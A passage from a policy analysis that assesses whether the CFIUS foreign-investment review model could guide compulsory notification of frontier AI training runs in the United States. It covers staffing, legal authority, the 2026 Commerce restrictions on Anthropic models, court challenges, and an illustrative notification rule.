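Belfield argues that frontier training is easy to oversee because the industry is concentrated. He expects governments to need to watch only five to ten companies. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three suppliers, while the goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. The Treasury, by contrast, looks through thousands of potential deals a year, and a $1 million stake in a start-up doesn't require visible infrastructure such as an electrical substation, as frontier training does.

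That argument is strong on where officials should look but weaker on what they would find, because an investment leaves better evidence than a training run does. Each deal has a closing date and a signed agreement specifying what the investor gets. A training run can pause, resume or continue as a different kind of training, so when it ends depends partly on how the end is defined.

An investment also has at least two parties, who both keep the paperwork, and either can file. A developer that trains a model on its own chips has no counterparty. The nearest equivalent is a cloud provider, but Google and Meta own large clusters themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal would have partly made up for this by letting officials compare a developer's report with the cluster owner's when the two were different companies.

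The hardest model to find is one that only the developer's own staff use, because methods that start from a released model don't apply. Officials might know the data center's address and how many chips it holds, and still have no sign that the model exists unless an insider tells them.

It is therefore easier to list the companies to question about AI than about investments, but harder to prove that one of them gave a false answer. A team could telephone every company on the list in a day. To check their answers, it would need billing records and training logs, which it could get only with the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand them.

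### How many people it would take

Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that, until the end of 2028, about 20 to 80 new models a year will be trained with more than 10^25 operations. If an analyst needs two weeks to estimate the training computation of each, the work would occupy roughly one to four people. The forecast implies at most about 40 models a year above 10^26 operations, which would occupy up to about two people.

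Watching data centers would take more work. Epoch AI's database lists 99 sites, which hold a little under half of the world's capacity. If the missing sites are on average half as large as the listed ones, there are about 230 of them, for a total of roughly 330. Checking each site for one day every three months would take about 1,300 working days a year, or six people.

These times per task are guesses, but even if each task took three times as long, the whole job would need only about 30 people. CFIUS agencies had 91 assigned staff in 2016, so the number of analysts is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

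Suitable staff may be hard to find. The team would need people who can read a training log and recognise an implausible one, and AI developers pay such people very well. BIS, the obvious agency to receive cloud and chip records, also has little capacity to spare. Tan cites GAO assessments that it was already overstretched enforcing controls on the chips themselves. The July text of the FRONTIER Act authorises no money even for reading developers' reports, and it does not appear to assign anyone to look for reports that developers fail to file.

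## Which parts of the investment precedent carry over to AI

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King suggested CFIUS as one possible model for a body to oversee the largest AI models. They wrote to the colleagues leading the Senate's work on AI, and Reed's office published the letter with a short framework (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024).

The framework would have required developers to notify the government before starting a training run above 10^26 operations and to get a licence before releasing the model. The licence would have determined how widely they could share it. A developer might have been allowed to publish the weights of a low-risk model but required to limit a riskier one to vetted customers.

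The senators listed four bodies that could hold these powers: an interagency body modelled on CFIUS, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency. They suggested the CFIUS model because it would bring together experts from several departments, and did not mention CFIUS's filing rules or its search for unfiled deals. Their December 2024 bill assigned the work to a new office at Commerce, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan. The bill also dropped the separate notice before training.

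The campaign group ControlAI also suggests a coordinating body like CFIUS as one option for a regulator that would license frontier developers. It advises against putting the regulator in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal limits on those agencies' dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies.

By 2026, people were citing precedents other than foreign-investment review. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the President's economic adviser, compared a possible security review of AI models to drug approval. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred the example of FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers.

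The committee structure would be of some use for AI. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the June letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. A committee would have made several departments discuss the decision first, though it might act more slowly in a real emergency.

### A list to borrow

CFIUS could tie its filing duty to export control lists because other agencies already maintained them. No such list exists for AI models. BIS abandoned its only control on model weights in May 2025 and formally removed it in November 2026. That leaves compute thresholds, which miss capable models that developers trained with little compute.

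*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says that AI has no "common measuring stick" like the hazard categories for nuclear facilities. It proposes that science, defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI, and the safeguards each level requires, within six months. That deadline seems optimistic, given how slowly BIS has identified emerging technologies.

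A supporter of the analogy could reply that CFIUS has also worked from an incomplete list since 2018, so an AI agency could start with one. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Kilcrease (2023) asked Congress to grant new powers to list emerging technologies specifically for investment screening.

BIS can also list an item quickly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet classified elsewhere. Developers could then see which technical features worried the government. BIS normally applies regional stability controls to items in this category, so listing a model there would probably make it a critical technology and require some foreign investors in its developer to file with CFIUS.

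But even a good list would be less useful for AI notification than it is for CFIUS. Export controls let CFIUS vary the duty to file by the investor's country, which exempts many harmless deals. A training run has no foreign buyer, so a list could only distinguish models by their own characteristics.

A list of dangerous abilities can't trigger notice before training, because the developer doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. The first notice would have to depend on compute or spending, and hazard levels could determine what the developer must report after testing the model.

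### A date to count from

Filing deadlines work for investments because a deal normally closes once. But AI developers may train a model in several stages, release it, and then change it every few weeks. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) warns that certifying a system at one point in time fails if the system changes before the next measurement. It proposes certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead.

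This is a serious problem for approval but a smaller one for notification. A notice only has to be accurate when the company sends it, and the company can update it. AI development also has some clear events that each leave a record, such as when a company commits chips to a run, lets its staff use the model or offers it to customers.

When a foreign investor gains new rights in an American business it has already invested in, the change can be a separate covered transaction under CFIUS rules. An AI rule could similarly require a new notice each time a model's total training computation doubled. If the first notice were due at 10^26 operations, a developer that trained a model to 10^27 would give notice at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10^26.

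Regular reports are simpler than event-based notice but can miss short runs that fall between reports. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) says that Anthropic asked BIS in 2024 to require reports twice a year instead of quarterly, which would have doubled the time between them. An event-based duty would avoid these gaps, and regular reports could still cover a company's general plans.

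### What a developer would get for filing

Safe harbor is the hardest part of CFIUS to copy. CFIUS can promise to leave a deal alone because the main facts, such as who the investor is and what rights it gets, are known when the deal is filed. Users may discover something important about an AI model months after its release, even if the developer told officials everything it knew. Commerce's June letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. A government that had promised never to restrict those models would have had to break its promise or ignore the warning.

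Rasser argues that certification could be valuable. He compares it to FedRAMP, a federal program that gives cloud services a security authorization many agencies can reuse, and thinks foreign governments might prefer American models that had passed a rigorous review. Nguyen and colleagues are more cautious. They say early evaluations would deserve only provisional confidence, and that few buyers would respect a certification that came only from industry. A developer that only sends a notice would not get this benefit, because it comes from passing a test.

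CFIUS has also begun to make its process smoother for investors. Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026) describes consultation before filing, an internal "shot clock" to limit delays and a Known Investor Program, but says the practical effect of many of these changes is uncertain. A reliable AI developer could similarly get a named contact and quick answers, though these would help little if the company doesn't need permission.

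A more useful promise might concern procedure. The government could agree that, except in an emergency, it would explain its concern to a developer that had filed and give it time to respond before restricting its model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model earns $20 million a day and its developer sees a 5% chance of an 18-day shutdown. The expected loss is

5% × 18 × $20 million = $18 million

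If filing reduced that chance to 4%, it would be worth $3.6 million to the developer. BIS's 2024 estimate implied about 333 hours of work a year for each company, or roughly $67,000 at $200 an hour.

The current voluntary system is vaguer about what developers gain by cooperating. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the route in the June executive order. A developer might reasonably conclude that cooperating will protect it. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, noted in October that the framework was still not public.

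### Selling a company, recalling a model

If CFIUS finds a harmful deal late, the President can still order the buyer to sell, but nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them and others have copied them.

The contrast is real, but it makes the investment remedy look better than it is. A buyer ordered to sell keeps what it has learned, and it may not comply. Dechert reports that the Justice Department went to court in February 2026 to enforce the order that Suirui sell Jupiter Systems, about three months after the deadline. The department called it the first case of its kind.

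The government may have a better remedy for a model that the developer runs on its own servers than for a completed investment. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide almost at once. On 26 June, Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use one of them again, which resembles the conditions CFIUS sets on who may see a technology. Under Rasser's proposal, a narrow weakness might require a fix and monitoring, a more serious one might require limited access and better logs, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

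The remedy therefore depends on how the developer plans to release the model. Late notice of a hosted service may still be useful, but once a company has published a model's weights, officials can do little except prepare for misuse. A notification rule should treat the publication of weights as a separate event and require notice before it happens.

### The power to ask

CFIUS acts under a specific statute on foreign investment, which the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2025) summarises. American companies must also file, but only because a foreigner is investing in them. A duty to report training runs would mostly bind American companies doing business at home. Congress could almost certainly create that duty under its power over interstate commerce, so the harder legal question is how much an agency can require without a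 new law.

In 2024, BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the same Act that contains CFIUS's statute. Section 705 lets the President collect information "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. It also lets the government inspect companies' books and records, which could help a team check a developer's figures.

Governments have mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI notes that BIS studied the AI industry this way in 1994. The 2024 proposal went further because its reporting duty had no end date and BIS could change the questions.

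The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that the Act was for emergencies and should not support peacetime demands unrelated to defence production. President George H. W. Bush had also complained in 1992 about using section 705 in peacetime. Bullock replies that the Act's text contains no such limit, and that Congress has expanded its definition of national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. He also points out that presidents of both parties have used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California in 2000 and 2001.

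Bullock's reading of the text is the stronger one, but no court considered it. He expected BIS to finish the rule and thought a lawsuit unlikely, partly because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to compulsory reporting in principle. The next President revoked the order behind the rule before either prediction could be tested.

Unlike CFIUS's statute, Section 705 also expires unless Congress periodically renews it. It is only a power to gather information, and Steptoe (2024) emphasises that BIS's proposal would not have let the agency order a company to change its security or testing. The proposal covered American companies' foreign branches but did not mention their foreign subsidiaries, so a company might have avoided it by training a model through one.

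The major questions doctrine could be another obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming power over a matter of vast economic and political significance needs clear authorization from Congress. According to Rasser, the doctrine was also central to the Court's February 2026 decision to strike down tariffs the President had imposed under emergency powers.

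A challenger could argue that supervising AI is plainly a matter of that size. The government could reply that asking at most 15 companies for information is a minor use of an express power. That reply seems strong for a survey, but it would be much weaker if BIS used the answers to decide which models a company could release.

### The June letter in court

The June 2026 licence demand raised this problem more sharply, because Commerce was restricting a product. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in Commerce's letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The other lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

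The military intelligence rule and the interim controls are both doubtful grounds for a worldwide ban on access by foreigners. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person. The interim controls come from section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which sets out an interagency process, and the letter had no interagency review. If the interim controls were a valid ground, the two models were arguably critical technologies under CFIUS's rules while the letter was in force, and some foreign investors in Anthropic would have had to file.

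Commerce also had to treat using a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a stretch, because a user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. BIS had said for years that providing cloud computing was not an export. The government could answer that foreign companies can use a model's answers to train their own models. The essay's reply is that programmers can also work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the export rules don't treat giving someone in the United States the finished program as a release of the code.

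Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington, DC, asking the judge to cancel the directive, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion claimed that the government exceeded its powers under the export control statute and the emergency economic powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that an AI model counts as "informational materials", which the emergency law protects from some controls, and relied on the major questions doctrine.

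Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). No ruling or dismissal appears to have become public since. The government can now argue that the court has nothing left to decide, and Legion can reply that Commerce could send another letter at any time.

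A ruling for Legion would not prevent a duty to notify, because the case concerns restrictions on access. But it would weaken the threat that now encourages developers to give notice voluntarily, which would strengthen the argument for a statute.

### Compelled speech

A developer could also argue that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The Supreme Court has been fairly tolerant of rules that require businesses to disclose plain commercial facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), it let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee unless you win" terms to mention that losing clients might owe costs. It was stricter in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), finding that California probably could not make pregnancy clinics that opposed abortion advertise state services that included it.

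A later case, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), is closer to AI. California required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The federal appeals court for the western states held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express views on controversial subjects. An AI developer might make the same argument against having to publish its opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe.

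These cases mainly concerned statements to the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's First Amendment objection to reporting its holdings to the securities regulator, stressing that the regulator was the only audience. A confidential notice of how many operations a company plans to use in a training run looks much more like that report than like a public statement about hate speech.

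Promising confidentiality does not always protect a disclosure rule in court, though. In 2021 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which later objected to BIS's survey, won a Supreme Court case against California's demand for the names of charities' major donors. California had promised to keep the names private but had accidentally posted almost 2,000 confidential donor forms online. The Court worried that people might stop supporting unpopular causes, a concern that has little to do with training runs. Still, a law that required measurable facts and kept them secure would be legally safer than one that required broad assessments and published them.

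### Burden, leaks and the slide into approval

The burden of paperwork is the weakest objection to notification. CFIUS reviewed or assessed 347 transactions in 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026), and some of the companies involved were small. Very few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, and those companies can afford the cost of filing.

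Leaks are a more serious concern. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The agency might also learn a company's release plans, which would be useful to competitors. But a notice doesn't have to include the model. It can give the size of the run and describe its security in general terms, and officials who need more can inspect it at the company's premises.

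CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that CAISI or BIS could receive sensitive information about capabilities and incidents and pass it to agencies that can use it. It also warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust abroad and keep civil society from responding. A notification law could address this by requiring the receiving agency to publish yearly totals, as CFIUS does.

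Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the best case that notification turns into approval. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how China began requiring companies to register algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators then started withholding registration until they were satisfied with a model's safety and political content. Loesel fears that American officials could use the same power to demand changes to models' outputs, and he would rather keep testing voluntary.

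Recent American disputes make the fear of misuse reasonable. MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California found in August 2026 that Pentagon actions against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation for its speech. A month later, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel Pentagon designation under a different law, according to HSF Kramer. A developer might well hesitate to give its plans to a government it was fighting in court.

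But keeping notice voluntary has not prevented a slide toward licensing. The June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that within weeks the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners. Conner describes the result as de facto licensing. A statute could offer more protection by stating that a company may proceed after giving notice and that officials need a separate legal power, and must give written reasons, to stop it.

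CFIUS is only a partial guide to AI notification, because it could already recommend blocking deals when filing became compulsory. Its history does show that powers can grow. Kilcrease wanted a stronger role for government lawyers as a check on possible "mission creep" at the committee.

The opposite objection is that notice without power is nearly useless. If officials learn that a company is about to start a dangerous run and can only send it questions, the notice may do no more than prove later that they knew. Rasser argues that an agency without authority to act will leave the government relying on unsuitable emergency tools, and that Congress should create both the evaluator and a narrow emergency power.

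He is right about a developer that refuses to cooperate, but many developers would cooperate, particularly on security, because they don't want anyone to steal their models. Officials who know about a run in advance can warn the company of a foreign hacking campaign, which CSET considers one of the government's most useful contributions. They can also help hospitals or power companies prepare for misuse of a new model.

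### An illustrative rule

The table illustrates what a short AI notification rule modeled on CFIUS's might look like. Nobody has proposed this rule. "The agency" could be CAISI, BIS or a committee.

| Clause | Illustrative text | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A company must give notice of a training run that it expects to bring a model above 10^26 operations, counting all stages of training. It must give further notice when its staff first use the model and before it releases the model or publishes the weights. The agency reviews the threshold every year. | Developers can estimate operations in advance, and BIS and the four senators chose the same figure. Evidence that the figure identifies dangerous models is weak, as DeepSeek-V3 showed. |
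| Deadline | Notice is due 30 days before training, or within two days of the decision to train if that is later. For internal use it is due on the first day, and for release or publication 30 days before. Training need not wait for a reply. | CFIUS and Executive Order 14409 both use 30 days. No published results show whether that is long enough to examine a model. |
| Contents | The company gives a contact, the planned operations, the location and owner of the chips, and the security around the weights. Before release it adds test results. It does not send weights or code. | BIS planned to ask about most of these subjects, and Anthropic and OpenAI accepted compulsory reporting in principle. Leaving out the weights limits the damage from a leak. |
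| Reply | Within 30 days the agency says that it has no questions, asks questions, or refers the matter to an agency with power to act. | CFIUS usually answers declarations on time, but a lapse in funding stopped its clock in 2025. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30. |
| Reward | The agency keeps the notice confidential. Except in an emergency, the government gives a company that filed accurately ten working days to respond before restricting its model. | Safe harbor persuaded investors to file before 2018. This promise is weaker, and nobody has tested it. |
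| Penalty | The maximum fine is $5 million or the cost of the run's computing, whichever is greater. A company that reports its own mistake pays less. | CFIUS uses a similar formula but has published no fine for failure to file. The Amidi case shows that the Treasury will fine a company for failing to give notice under another program. |
| Search | A team compares notices with chip sales, cloud bills and satellite images, and can demand billing records and training logs. It runs a protected line for employees and publishes an estimate of what it misses. | Outside researchers can find large clusters but rarely identify runs. CSET recommends a secure line for whistleblowers. CFIUS does not estimate how many deals it misses. |

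Under this rule, if the company settled its plan for the earlier run from 1 May to 13 June on 1 March, it would have to give notice by 1 April, and the agency's reply would be due on the day training started. If the company decided only on 20 April, it would have to give notice by 22 April, and the reply might not arrive until 22 May, when the run was almost half complete. The company would notify the agency again on 20 June, when its staff began using the model, and by 2 August for a release on 1 September.

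The maximum fine for failing to report that run would be about $208 million, the cost of renting 100,000 chips for 43.4 days at $2 an hour each. Even a hundredth of that would be more than CFIUS has publicly imposed on anyone for failing to file.

BIS could probably use section 705 to impose the duties to report and answer questions, as long as that section remained in force. The larger fine would need a new statute. The reward would need one too, because an agency that only collects information cannot promise how the rest of the government will treat a model.
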